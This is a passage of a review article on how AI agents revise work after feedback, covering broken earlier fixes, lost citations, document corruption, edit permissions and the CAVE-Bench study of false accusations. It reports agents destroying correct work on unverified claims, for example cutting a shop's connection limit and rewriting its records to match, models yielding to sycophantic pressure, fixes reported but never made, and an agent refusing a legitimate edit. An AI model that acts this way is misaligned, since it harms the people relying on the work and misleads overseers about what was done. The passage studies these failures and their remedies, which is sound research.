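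The human check covered only breaks the judge had reported, so the judge may have missed others. Inconsistent scoring could inflate the rate, because any fall in a score counts as a break. But it is unlikely to explain most of the damage, because the same judge scored LangChain's agent after both kinds of feedback, and the agent broke 8.5% of criteria after self-reflection and 38.6% after content feedback.

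In one case, a user asked a model to vary the sentence lengths in a report on the software company Palantir. The model's revision left out the company's plans to expand beyond government customers. It also added that Palantir's software linked financial records and travel logs, which the original passage hadn't mentioned.

### Undoing earlier fixes

On 75 of the questions, Chen and colleagues had each agent revise its report three times, with one new content request each time. The agents kept satisfying about 90% of the newest requests, but they undid some of their earlier fixes. Sonar's reports went from satisfying 90% of all the requests it had received after the first revision to 66% after the third.

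The 66% includes the newest request, which Sonar had just tried to satisfy. If its final reports satisfied 90% of the newest requests, they satisfied only about 54% of the two older ones. The conversation still contained the older requests, so Sonar could have checked its reports against them.

By the last revision, the agents were still breaking 20–30% of the criteria they had previously met. An agent that satisfied every request and broke nothing would have finished with coverage 9 points higher than OpenAI's agent and 26 points higher than Sonar.

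A user with several requests may do better to send them together. When Chen and colleagues put more criteria into one message, the agents still satisfied most of them, coverage rose and break rates fell. The researchers suggest that agents edit less disruptively when they have more to fix. But part of the fall in break rates may come from how the rate is calculated. The criteria that a revision could break include those the original partly met, and some of these may be among the user's requests. Their scores are unlikely to fall when the user has just asked the agent to improve them.

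### Lost citations

A revision can keep a fact but drop the source that supports it. To detect this, Chen and colleagues had a model extract the claims from each report and check them against the web pages the report cited.

After content feedback, the average number of supported claims in a report by OpenAI's agent fell from 20.6 to 11.4, while total claims fell only from 64.0 to 55.5. Sonar often dropped its citations altogether, leaving none in 68% of its reports after self-reflection and 21% after format feedback. DR Tulu was much more stable, with 43.0 supported claims before content feedback and 42.4 after.

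In one example, a user asked for more detail about the strengths of DeepSeek R1, a language model. The revision cut the reference list from 34 entries to 20 and removed the citation markers from the text, so a reader couldn't tell which claim each remaining reference supported.

### Starting again with every revision

The agents in MR DRE used models from 2025 or earlier. Chen and colleagues also tried o3-deep-research, a stronger agent from OpenAI, on ten questions, which is too few for a fair comparison. It broke 19.1% of criteria after content feedback.

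A later study, *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026), had a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and two GPT-4.1 models revise reports on 50 tasks. The feedback described weaknesses in the research and left the agent to find the missing facts. For a report on a company's finances, for example, the feedback was to use the quarterly filings instead of annual totals.

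The first revision raised every model's average score by 8 to 15 points. The table shows the results of the second. "Text kept" is the share of five-word sequences that survived from the previous version.

| Model | Unmet criteria gained | Met criteria lost | Citations kept | Text kept | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2% | 23.6% | 27.0% | 1.8% | −5.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 27.5% | 18.6% | 37.2% | 6.6% | +1.3 |
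| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.5% | 9.0% | 54.0% | 26.7% | +4.0 |

All three models gained criteria at similar rates, so their scores differed mostly because of the criteria they lost. GPT-4.1 gained 219 criteria across the 50 reports and lost 281.

Sabharwal and colleagues attribute the losses to the agents planning the research, searching the web and writing a whole new report each time, even if the user wants only a small change. Any fact the model doesn't carry over is lost. In the report on the company's finances, the first revision replaced a correct income figure with a wrong one and dropped a $500 million debt from a list.

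DeepSeek kept the most text and lost the fewest criteria, which supports this explanation, although three models are too few to establish it. Its approach also used many input tokens, about 4 million per report in the second revision, which was 58% more than for its first draft.

Weak reports benefited most from another round of revision. The GPT-4.1 reports that improved in the second revision had averaged 44.7 points beforehand, while those that didn't had averaged 66.2. Some of this difference is probably chance, since an agent that starts again will often follow an unusually good report with a more ordinary one. Even so, a user with a good draft has more to lose from asking for a new one.

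### Edit plans and separate revisers

Chen and colleagues tested two ways of discouraging full rewrites. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the feedback into a step-by-step edit plan, with an instruction to carry out only those steps. In the second, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small general-purpose model that could search the web, revised the report in place of the agent that had written it. The table shows the break rates on the 75-question set.

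| Agent and feedback | No remedy | Edit plan | Separate reviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, content | 29.6% | 16.1% | 10.7% |
| DR Tulu, content | 25.6% | 14.1% | 9.5% |
| OpenAI, format | 19.1% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| DR Tulu, format | 13.1% | 12.1% | 12.6% |

After content feedback, the reviser cut the break rate by more than 60% for both agents and followed slightly more of the requests than they did. Coverage rose by more than five points with the reviser, but fell or stayed about the same when the agents revised their own reports. An agent that is good at research may therefore be a poor choice for editing its own report.

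Neither remedy helped much when the feedback was about format. A request to vary sentence lengths, for example, applies to the whole report, so a plan can't confine the edits to one section.

The reviser also made some of the citation problems worse. After content feedback, the share of cited claims that the sources supported fell by 30.4 points when the reviser changed OpenAI's reports, compared with 22.2 points when the agent revised its own work. After format feedback, the share of all claims with support rose slightly when DR Tulu revised its own reports, but fell by 20.1 points when the reviser changed them.

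Developers can also train a model to preserve content. *RLDE* (2026) describes an editing model trained with a penalty for removing meaning. The penalty raised the average length of its edited texts from 55% to 97% of the original, and a measure of retained meaning from 0.62 to 0.93. Readability improved less with the penalty, by 10.1 points instead of 14.2, presumably because cutting difficult passages easily makes a text more readable.

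### Twenty edits in a row

Damage also builds up when a model edits the same document many times. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this with pairs of instructions in which the second should reverse the first. In one pair, the first instruction is to split an accounting ledger into a separate file for each type of expense, and the second is to merge the files again in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger, so the researchers can measure the damage by comparing the result with the original, without a reference answer for each edit.

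The documents were real and came from 52 fields, including recipes, subtitles, music notation and computer code. Most were a few pages long. Each model carried out ten of these round trips on a document, or 20 edits in total. Every edit took place in a new session, in which the model also received several files on related topics that it didn't need.

A program scores the result by breaking the document into parts and comparing them with the original. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% and the tips for 20%. If the ingredients score 0.75 and everything else is perfect, the recipe scores 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.90. Writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg does not lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it considerably.

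The table shows average scores for five of the 19 models, on a scale where 100 means nothing was lost. The last column shows the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
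| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT 5.1 | 90.8 | 69.9 | 60.5 | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The top three models lost an average of 25% by the end, and the average across all 19 models was 50%. Individual documents usually deteriorated in sudden drops rather than gradually. Large drops accounted for more than 80% of each model's total loss, though most of Gemini's runs had none. A user could therefore see several perfect edits and then lose a large part of the document in the next one.

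Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. After 20 edits, Gemini, the best model overall, scored at least 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields.

Models damaged longer documents more. GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Laban and colleagues also tested four GPT models with file-editing tools, and all four scored lower than they did without them, by an average of 6 points. The tools allowed small, targeted edits, but the models often rewrote whole files. The tools were basic, so a better-designed editor might produce different results.

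### Missing content and altered content

Laban and colleagues also separated deletion from alteration by counting the parts of each document before and after a round trip. If a recipe went from 12 ingredients to nine, they counted the missing three as deletion and attributed the rest of the damage to alteration. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest models mostly altered it. The count can't distinguish an altered ingredient from one the model replaced with an invented one, but both are hard to spot.

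This makes damage by the best models harder to catch. A user may notice that a document is a third shorter, but a wrong quantity in a complete list of ingredients looks just like the correct ones.

A revision can damage a spreadsheet even when every visible number is right. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), which tests edits to office files, describes an agent that replaced the formula for an average with its result, so the average would no longer change if someone updated the data. In another case, the agent changed the threshold for calling something delayed but left a 15-minute delay labelled "on time" elsewhere in the document.

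Laban and colleagues' results are only indirect evidence about critiques. They didn't point out a flaw in the document, and they often told the model to reorganise all of it. They found that tasks like splitting and merging did more damage than local changes, so correcting one date should be much safer. A round trip also combines two edits, and the score can't show which one caused the damage.

Still, the study shows that a model can damage a document even when its instructions are clear and correct. A model judge in the study also labelled 16.7% of about 12,400 edits as only partly carried out, though the sample was chosen to include many edits from runs that had gone badly.

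The damage rates are probably lower for the newest models. The final score rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, which came out 16 months later, and companies have since released stronger models.

### Replacing only named passages

A surer way to protect the rest of a document is to stop the model from rewriting the whole thing. The *RINI* method does this for research proposals that claim credit for an idea from an earlier paper. A model compares the proposal's claims with the earlier paper, then suggests at most four replacements, quoting the exact passage each one would replace. A program checks that each quoted passage appears exactly once in the proposal and that the edits are small enough. If any check fails, the original stays as it was.

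One proposal presented a way of scoring search results as its own invention, although an earlier system called ColBERT already used it. RINI made four edits and left the research plan unchanged. One edit credited ColBERT, and another turned the proposal's claims of better performance into questions for the experiment to test.

The table compares RINI with two methods that let the model revise the whole proposal. The repair rates cover 240 proposals that needed correction, and the other columns cover all 360 in the study.

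| Method | Successful repairs | Revisions with new errors about credit | Technical method preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINI | 72.2% | 0 of 360 | 358 of 360 |
| Full revision with the earlier paper | 39.1% | 29 of 360 | 344 of 360 |
| Full revision without it | 11.7% | 16 of 360 | 359 of 360 |

Given the same evidence, RINI repaired far more proposals than full revision and did less damage. RINI also checked each claim before editing, so the comparison can't show how much of this came from the limit on edits. The limit probably explains more of the difference in damage than of the difference in repairs.

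After RINI's edits, 25.9% of the 240 proposals still needed correction. Some of these may be proposals whose edits the program rejected, since a rejection leaves the original error in place.

### Permission for a single edit

Limiting the passages a model may change doesn't help if someone else edits the document while the model is working. Suppose an agent reads a paper to correct its title, and a co-author rewrites a section in the meantime. If the agent then saves its copy of the whole file, it overwrites the co-author's changes.

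*REVGUARD* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind MR DRE) addresses both problems by giving the agent permission for one edit to one version of a document. The permission lists the files the agent may change, the maximum number of changed lines and the exact passages it must keep. To change a title, for example, the permission might allow two changed lines in one file and protect the author's name and the section labels. A model writes the permission from the user's instruction, and in one version of the system a second model reviews it. A program then checks the proposed edit against the permission and saves the edit only if it complies and the document hasn't changed since the check.

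The researchers tested this on documents in LaTeX, a common format for scientific papers. They deliberately introduced faults, such as deleting a protected section, before the agent could save its work. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed and how many faults reached the saved document. It includes Git, the standard tool programmers use to combine changes.

| How the edit was saved | Tasks completed | Faults saved |
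|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Replacing a passage, with no checks | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Merging with Git | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| With a permission written by one model | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| With a permission reviewed by a second model | 151 of 180 | 0 |

Git completed all 36 tasks that involved simultaneous edits. But it only checks whether two sets of changes fit together, so it can't detect deletions the user never asked for. It reported no conflict in 176 of its 180 runs and let 123 faults through.

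The researchers planted the 132 faults saved without checks, so these faults show only how often damage gets through once it exists, not how often models cause it. The planted faults were also the same kinds that the permissions protect against. The permissions wouldn't catch a false statement that the agent added within the lines it was allowed to change.

### When the limits block a good edit

The permissions also interfered with some legitimate edits. In one task, the user asked for a new title, but the permission protected a longer passage that included the old one. One agent refused to make the change. Another kept the old title in a hidden comment, which made it fail the task.

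In the main test, 31 of the 48 reviewed permissions allowed the intended edit without unnecessary restrictions, up from 24 before the review. Most of the extra restrictions did no harm, since agents still completed 46 of the 48 tasks, compared with 44 when they used permissions the researchers wrote by hand. In one of those four failures with handwritten permissions, the agent detected a planted fault and cancelled both the fault and its own edit.

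Not all the failures count as blocked edits. Of the eight incomplete tasks in the main test, three involved a mistyped citation command and two came from agents that ran out of steps. Chen, Yu and colleagues also describe a permitted edit from a later test that was still wrong, because the agent changed a phrase in a comment instead of the same phrase in a heading.

Limits on a revision do the most harm when they rest on a wrong diagnosis. *Agent Mesh* (2026), which reports failures in a system of coding agents, describes an agent that could read and change only the files that an earlier step had identified as faulty. The fault was in another file, and the agent spent 107 turns on the repair without making an accepted change.

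A critique can be just as incomplete. If correcting the closing date in the leisure centre's notice made another date wrong, a model allowed to change only the sentences the manager mentioned would have to leave that error in place. The model therefore needs a way to ask to change other sentences.

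## Whether models reject mistaken critiques

Adherence counts only valid critiques, so a model that follows every critique gets a perfect score, even if it changes the leisure centre's correct £24 fee to £29 because the manager asked it to.

### Two rates instead of one

To catch this, researchers can give a model both valid and mistaken critiques and calculate a rate for each:

valid critiques applied = valid critiques the model acted on / all valid critiques

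false critiques applied = mistaken critiques the model acted on / all mistaken critiques

Suppose a model receives 100 critiques, of which 90 are valid and 10 are mistaken. The table shows four ways it might respond. The last two columns show the number of good changes minus the harm from bad ones, assuming each bad change cancels out two or ten good ones, respectively.

| Model | Valid applied | False applied | Good changes | Bad changes | Net, if a bad change costs 2 | Net, if it costs 10 |
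|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys everything | 100% | 100% | 90 | 10 | 70 | −10 |
| Eager | 95% | 60% | 85.5 | 6 | 73.5 | 25.5 |
| Cautious | 70% | 10% | 63 | 1 | 61 | 53 |
| Ignores everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The eager model makes 22.5 more good changes than the cautious one and five more bad ones, so it is the better choice unless a bad change does more than 4.5 times as much harm as a good change does good. If someone will read the draft again, a bad change may take only a minute to fix. But a wrong price in a notice sent to every member could easily outweigh five small improvements.

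The balance also depends on how many critiques are mistaken. If 30 of the 100 critiques were mistaken, the eager model would make 17.5 more good changes and 15 more bad ones, and the break-even point would fall from 4.5 to about 1.2.

Measuring only the second rate would be just as misleading. The controlled experiments showed that some models don't follow correct critiques, and a model like that will seem good at rejecting false ones.

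### How often critiques are wrong

In *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students check 657 points from peer reviews of 40 machine learning papers. They found that 15.2% of the listed weaknesses were wrong about the paper or relied on a false premise about it, and that 26.4% of the questions were already answered in the paper. A needless question usually does less harm than a false criticism, but it might lead a model to explain the same thing twice.

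Model reviewers make mistakes too. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) looked at 17,500 comments by the AI reviewer CodeRabbit that developers had rejected. Of these, 58.0% were invalid, mostly because they reported problems that didn't exist. The other 42% were valid suggestions that clashed with a deliberate design choice or with the developer's preferences. These percentages cover only rejected comments, so they don't show how often CodeRabbit was wrong overall.

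A mistaken critique can look as careful as a good one. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a model reviewer that claimed to find an error in a correct derivation and proposed a revision that led away from the right answer. On a chess problem whose answer is 38, the same reviewer confidently stated a general formula that gives 42.

### Early work (2023–2024)

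Research on whether models reject mistaken critiques began with conversations, where the model had only an answer to revise. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* credits Sharma and colleagues (2023) with a systematic study that traced sycophancy partly to training on human feedback. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) reports that the FlipFlop experiment by Laban and colleagues (2023) showed that models' accuracy drops after a generic challenge to their answers.

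Models can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one when they try to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, cites a study by Huang and colleagues (2023) as evidence of this.

*FB-Bench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models improve a poor answer after user feedback and whether they keep a good answer when the user questions it, supplies false information or claims expertise. Its 591 Chinese conversations are based on real chats and cover tasks such as mathematics, translation and coding. GPT-4o graded the replies against checklists and agreed with human annotators about 91% of the time. The table shows five of the 27 models tested.

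| Model | Correcting errors | Holding firm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.2 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 69.9 | 67.3 |
| InternLM3 8B | 50.9 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.2 | 38.2 |

InternLM3 and Llama corrected errors about equally well, but InternLM3 rejected mistaken critiques more than twice as often. A test with only valid feedback would have given them similar scores. The two columns aren't on the same scale, because a reply could earn partial credit for correcting some of the errors but got either full credit or none for rejecting a mistaken critique.

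Graders need to read beyond a model's opening words. In one example, a user doubted a model's correct ranking of four competitors. The model thanked the user and agreed that its earlier answer was wrong, but then worked through the puzzle again, gave the same ranking and received full marks.

### Correct and incorrect suggestions

Nee and colleagues measured both rates on 600 multiple-choice questions with four options. The user suggested a wrong option if the model's first answer was right, and the right option if it was wrong. The researchers reanalysed published results for seven models, leaving out 45 questions with faulty options, and ran three small models themselves. The table shows six of the ten models.

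| Model | Adopted the right answer when the user suggested it | Abandoned a right answer when the user suggested a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.9% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.2% | 19.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.8% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35.8% | 49.9% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 100% | 100% |

SmolLM3 did whatever the user suggested, so it would have had perfect adherence in a test with only correct suggestions. Gemma 3 4B was more likely to give up a right answer than to accept one. GPT-4o did better on both rates than the cautious model in the earlier example, which shows that a model can resist bad suggestions without rejecting good ones.

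These models are old, and the test is narrow. The users gave no reasons for their suggestions, so a model could rely only on what it already knew to tell good suggestions from bad ones. A critique of a document usually explains what is wrong, and the model can check that explanation.

The effect of citing an authority varied by model. Gemma 3 4B abandoned correct answers 36.5 percentage points more often when the user said that an expert or textbook disagreed than when the user only expressed doubt. For Qwen3 4B, the two messages had about the same effect.

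Training a model to resist pressure can make it worse at accepting evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* tested this on four small open models. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B gave up 70.5% of its right answers when a user suggested a wrong one, and corrected 60.7% of its wrong answers when it received a reference note with relevant evidence. On a set of fact-checking questions, training it to keep right answers under pressure reduced the rate at which it gave in by 32.9 points, but also reduced the rate at which it accepted evidence by about 50 points. On a set of maths problems, training it to accept evidence also made it give in to pressure more often.

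The researchers then trained each model on both goals at once. By their count, the two abilities still failed to improve together in seven of 16 combinations of model and dataset. The parts of each model active in the two behaviours overlapped substantially, which may be why it is hard to change one without the other.

### False accusations against finished work

An agent that accepts a mistaken critique can do damage that a wrong quiz answer does not, such as deleting a file or switching off a service. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAVE-Bench, which tests whether agents accept such critiques. It has 365 tasks in six areas, including coding, file management and financial transactions. In about half of the tasks, the agent takes over work that is already correct, along with a record of the reasons for it. In the rest, the agent does the work itself,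 and the run counts only if the result is correct.

The agent then encounters a claim that this work has caused a problem. The claim is always false, but the facts that would disprove it are in systems the agent can't access. The agent can still find the reasons for the original decision. The claim doesn't include a remedy, so the agent has to choose what to do.

After the agent stops, a program runs a fixed set of tests on the work it leaves. The harm is the share of these tests that fail. In one task, the correct work is code that divides sums of money without losing a cent. The program tests 17 divisions, 12 into equal shares and five into unequal ones. If the agent breaks only the five unequal divisions, the harm is 5/17, or 29%. A rewrite that still accounts for every cent scores 0, however much of the code it changes.

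The researchers ran 14 recent models in Claude Code. The table shows seven of them. All figures are shares of runs.

| Model | Accepted blame, at least partly | Damaged the work | Damaged it despite citing the evidence for keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% | 11.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% | 7.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% | 3.3% |
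| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68.7% | 60.0% | 1.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% | 6.8% |

Overall, the 14 models damaged the work in about 37% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 damaged the work more often than they accepted blame, so a grader who read only their replies would have missed many of the failures.

In one task, someone blamed a website's security certificate settings for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the existing setting even though it had recognised that there was no replacement certificate and that the removal would cut off secure access to the site. Three other models with the same information kept the setting and asked the certificate provider to investigate.

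Mao and colleagues emphasise that stronger models often damage the work after finding evidence that supports the original version. This happened in 59% of the damaging runs for both Claude models. But that figure is high partly because these models nearly always find the evidence. Sonnet 5 damaged the work in 8% of the runs where it made full use of the evidence and in 73% of the other runs, of which there were only about 22. Finding the evidence seems to help a great deal, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it.

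A model judge labeled whether the agents accepted blame and whether they used the evidence. In a sample of 60 runs, its labels matched those of experts 85% of the time for accepting blame and 88% for using the evidence. The damage figures are more reliable because they come from the replayed events.

### Authority and recent work

An average of 35.8% of the replayed events failed when an authority backed the accusation, compared with 10.7% when the concern appeared as a neutral, unresolved item. Failure rates were almost as high when the pressure came from supposed evidence (34.4%) or urgency (32.4%). The comparison with neutral wording is uneven because each kind of pressure appeared in different tasks, and many of the neutral tasks seem to involve only a doubt in the agent's notes, not an accusation.

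In one of two paired runs, the model accepted an authoritative claim without evidence. An online shop's system allowed 64 connections at once, because records showed that demand reached about 60 and that a much lower limit had caused failures. A colleague said that a policy neither model could read required a limit of eight. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 both refused to change the limit without seeing the policy. When the colleague repeated the claim more firmly and cited a section of the policy, Sonnet 5 still refused, but Opus 5 treated the second message as proof. It reduced the limit to eight and rewrote the project's records to match. After the change, about 85% of the replayed events failed.

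Agents weren't more likely to defend work they had just done and checked. Sonnet 5 damaged 17.5% of the work it had just completed, compared with 6.4% of the work it had taken over. For Qwen 3.8 Max, the figures were 26.9% and 7.6%. Four of the weaker models instead damaged more of the work they had taken over. The two groups contained different tasks, so some of these gaps may come from the tasks themselves.

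How often a model causes damage also depends on the software that runs it as an agent. Grok 4.5 caused damage in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode, another coding agent.

### When deference is reasonable

An agent that can't check a claim has some reason to trust the person making it. A colleague who reports a fault in a remote system can probably see that system, and most such reports at work are presumably true. All such reports in CAVE-Bench are false, so believing colleagues looks worse in the test than it might at work.

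Mao and colleagues reply that the agent can keep the work and ask for the missing evidence without having to decide who is right.

This answers most of the objection, because asking usually causes only a delay, while a mistaken deletion can take a website offline. Trusting a report of a fault also doesn't require accepting every remedy. GPT-5.6 Sol could have treated the certificate as faulty and still left it in place until a new one was ready.

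The reply is weaker when waiting does harm or nobody is available to answer. If a payment system really were sending money to the wrong account, a colleague would want the agent to pause the payments before asking questions. CAVE-Bench would count even a cautious pause as damage if it made the replayed payments fail. Its scores therefore measure how well agents protect correct work, but not whether they balance this correctly against the need to respond to a real emergency.

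Current models seem much better at rejecting false claims they can check. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), two frontier models with access to the original source rejected a confidently stated wrong value in every trial. They also resisted repeated pressure or a fabricated source in at least 90% of trials. An 8-billion-parameter model resisted in at most 27%.

### An evidence rule and a gate

Mao and colleagues tested, on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3 in four coding agents, ways to prevent the damage. One was a written rule that required the agent to present new, independently checkable evidence from the workspace before undoing or deleting any verified work. Another was a gate, a program that watched for signs that the agent was accepting false blame or overlooking evidence. When it detected them, it blocked the next irreversible action until the agent cited suitable evidence or a user confirmed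 the action a second time.

| Remedy | Accepted blame, at least partly | Damaged the work | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 41.9% | 34.4% |
| Evidence rule | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.4% |
| Gate | 18.5% | 10.8% | 8.9% |

Both remedies prevented most of the damage, and the gate cut the average harm by 74%. A simpler gate that checked every irreversible action did nearly as well.

But an agent that refused to change anything would do no damage, and CAVE-Bench couldn't detect the problem because it has no valid accusations. Adherence has the reverse weakness. The lack of valid accusations matters especially for the evidence rule, which accepts only evidence from the workspace. The facts that would settle a CAVE-Bench accusation are always elsewhere, so the rule comes close to forbidding the changes that the benchmark counts as harmful. It would also delay a necessary repair if the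 proof were in another system. Mao and colleagues say their design could include justified accusations, which would make it possible to measure both rates.

### Correct programs in the hands of a model reviewer

A model that reviews code often writes the critique and the revision together, so a mistaken critique can lead straight to a bad edit. In November 2026, Farrag measured how often this happens by repeating an earlier study by Jin and Chen with newer models. Six models reviewed short Python and Java programs, some correct and some with bugs. They gave only a verdict under one prompt, while under another they also had to explain and fix any fault.

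The models rejected 10.6% of the programs labelled correct when they gave only a verdict, and 16.0% when they also had to explain and fix. Of their 406 edits to those programs, 335 passed the tests, 50 failed them and 21 didn't run, so 17.5% of the edits broke the program.

However, further checks found that 79 of the programs labeled correct failed on inputs they should have handled. One of these checks found 39 of the defective programs, and a model had already named the defect in 29 of those. A test that counted those critiques as mistaken would reward a model for ignoring them.

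With the labels corrected, the models rejected only 5.9% of correct programs under the longer prompt. But the share of harmful edits rose to 28.9% (35 of 121), because many edits that had seemed harmless were to programs that did contain bugs. The 95% confidence interval for that share is wide, from 14% to 44%.

By comparison, 93.1% of the fixes to programs with known bugs passed the tests. If a team had 100 programs, 10 of them with bugs, and applied every fix the models proposed, it could expect to repair about nine and break one or two. About a third of the programs the models flagged as buggy would be correct, so a developer should confirm each reported bug before accepting the fix.

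Farrag let OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6.2 Astra, run code while it reviewed 300 programs, but it ran the program under review only once. It used commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own version and ran only that. Codex rejected 26 of the 143 correct programs. Running the original program on the input that supposedly caused the failure could have shown whether the complaint was true.

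### Recognising a misinformed review

A prose critique is harder to test, so a model has to compare it with the document. Ryu and colleagues gave eight models the text of each paper and asked them to identify the misinformed points in its reviews. They scored the models with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of misinformed points that a model finds with the share of the points it flags that are misinformed.

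| Model | F1 | Agreement with experts (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.482 | 0.341 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.464 | 0.357 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.448 | 0.378 |
| GPT-4o | 0.385 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.383 | 0.301 |

An F1 score of 0.48 could mean that a model finds about half of the misinformed points and is wrong about half of the points it flags. If 18 out of 100 points were misinformed, roughly the share in this study, the model would reject about nine of them along with about nine of the 82 sound points. If it then acted on every point it hadn't rejected, it would apply about 89% of the sound points and about half of the misinformed ones.

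The models did worst on criticisms that came without reasons. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 didn't correctly identify a single misinformed one. The researchers attribute this partly to the criticisms often being matters of opinion. When a reviewer did give reasons, splitting the argument into separate premises, including unstated ones, and checking each of them improved the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 score on these arguments rose from 0.137 to 0.466. Some of the gain may come from a change in the definition, which now counted a whole argument as misinformed if a single premise was false.

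Experts also found the task difficult. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was typically only 0.49 within the groups of students. The models also didn't see the papers' figures or appendices, which sometimes contained the answer. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers left out reasoning models, so newer models may well do better.

Claude Sonnet 4's F1 score rose slightly, from 0.448 to 0.498, when it could also read the authors' replies to their reviewers. The improvement came from arguments, where the authors could point out which premise was false. A user who forwards someone else's comments to a model could likewise note which ones they dispute and why.

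## Cosmetic edits and reported fixes that were never made

A model can accept a valid critique and reply as if it has fixed the problem when it hasn't. Suppose the leisure centre's notice also had a link to a refund form, and the manager said the link was broken. The model could fail to fix the link in three ways.

| Failure | What the model does | Why it can pass a quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic edit | Changes the link's text from "Click here" to "Refund form" but keeps the broken address | The link looks different |
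| Fix that doesn't work | Gives the link a new address, which is also broken | The model changed the right thing |
| Fix reported but not made | Leaves the link alone and replies that it has repaired it | The manager may read only the reply |

Comparing the two versions reveals the third failure or an identical resubmission, but someone has to click the link to catch the other two failures.

### When a changed line counts as a fix

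Code review tools can detect when a developer edits the lines that a comment refers to. Alenezi tested whether the comment can be treated as resolved at that point, using 441 simulated review comments about small Python programs. Each comment was followed by a few scripted revisions, such as a cosmetic edit and then a real fix, or a fix that a later edit undid. At every revision, six or seven hidden tests checked whether the problem was still there.

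A case is one problem at one revision, and in 631 cases the problem was still there. The changed-line rule wrongly marked 460 of them (73%) as fixed. In 137 cases there had not yet been a relevant edit, and the published breakdown implies that the rule got all of these right. It was therefore wrong in 460 of the 494 cases (93%) where there had been a relevant edit.

Alenezi also tried a pattern-based check, which accepted a revision if the function contained more safety features than before, such as conditions and error handling. The table compares how often each method wrongly counted a problem as fixed. The last two columns show Alenezi's proposed alternative, which runs tests written for each comment.

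| Why the problem was still there | Cases | Changed line | Pattern check | One test | Three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic edit | 194 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Partial fix | 145 | 82% | 93% | 100% | 25% |
| A later edit to the same function undid the fix | 49 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A later edit to a helper function undid the fix | 93 | 91% | 92% | 83% | 30% |
| A later change to a setting undid the fix | 13 | 100% | 100% | 69% | 17% |
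| All cases, including the 137 with no relevant edit | 631 | 73% | 37% | 37% | 11% |

The pattern check never accepted a cosmetic edit as a fix, because reformatting a line adds no safety features. But it accepted 93% of partial fixes, which add a condition, but the wrong one. The changed-line rule also missed 41 real fixes in which a developer added code around the original line and left the line itself unchanged.

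### Tests for each comment

Alenezi gives the example of a function that wrongly accepted the quantity −3. Three tests could check that the revised function rejects −3, rejects 0 and still accepts 7. A program runs the tests on the new revision and records the results, along with every function and setting the tests used. If a later revision changes any of those functions or settings, the program runs the tests again.

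This matters when a later change elsewhere in the code undoes a fix. Suppose the developer moves the check into a helper function, and a colleague later edits the helper so that it accepts 0 again. The line the reviewer commented on hasn't changed, but the tests depend on the helper, so they run again and fail, and the comment reopens. If someone renames the function and the tests can't run, the program marks the comment as undetermined.

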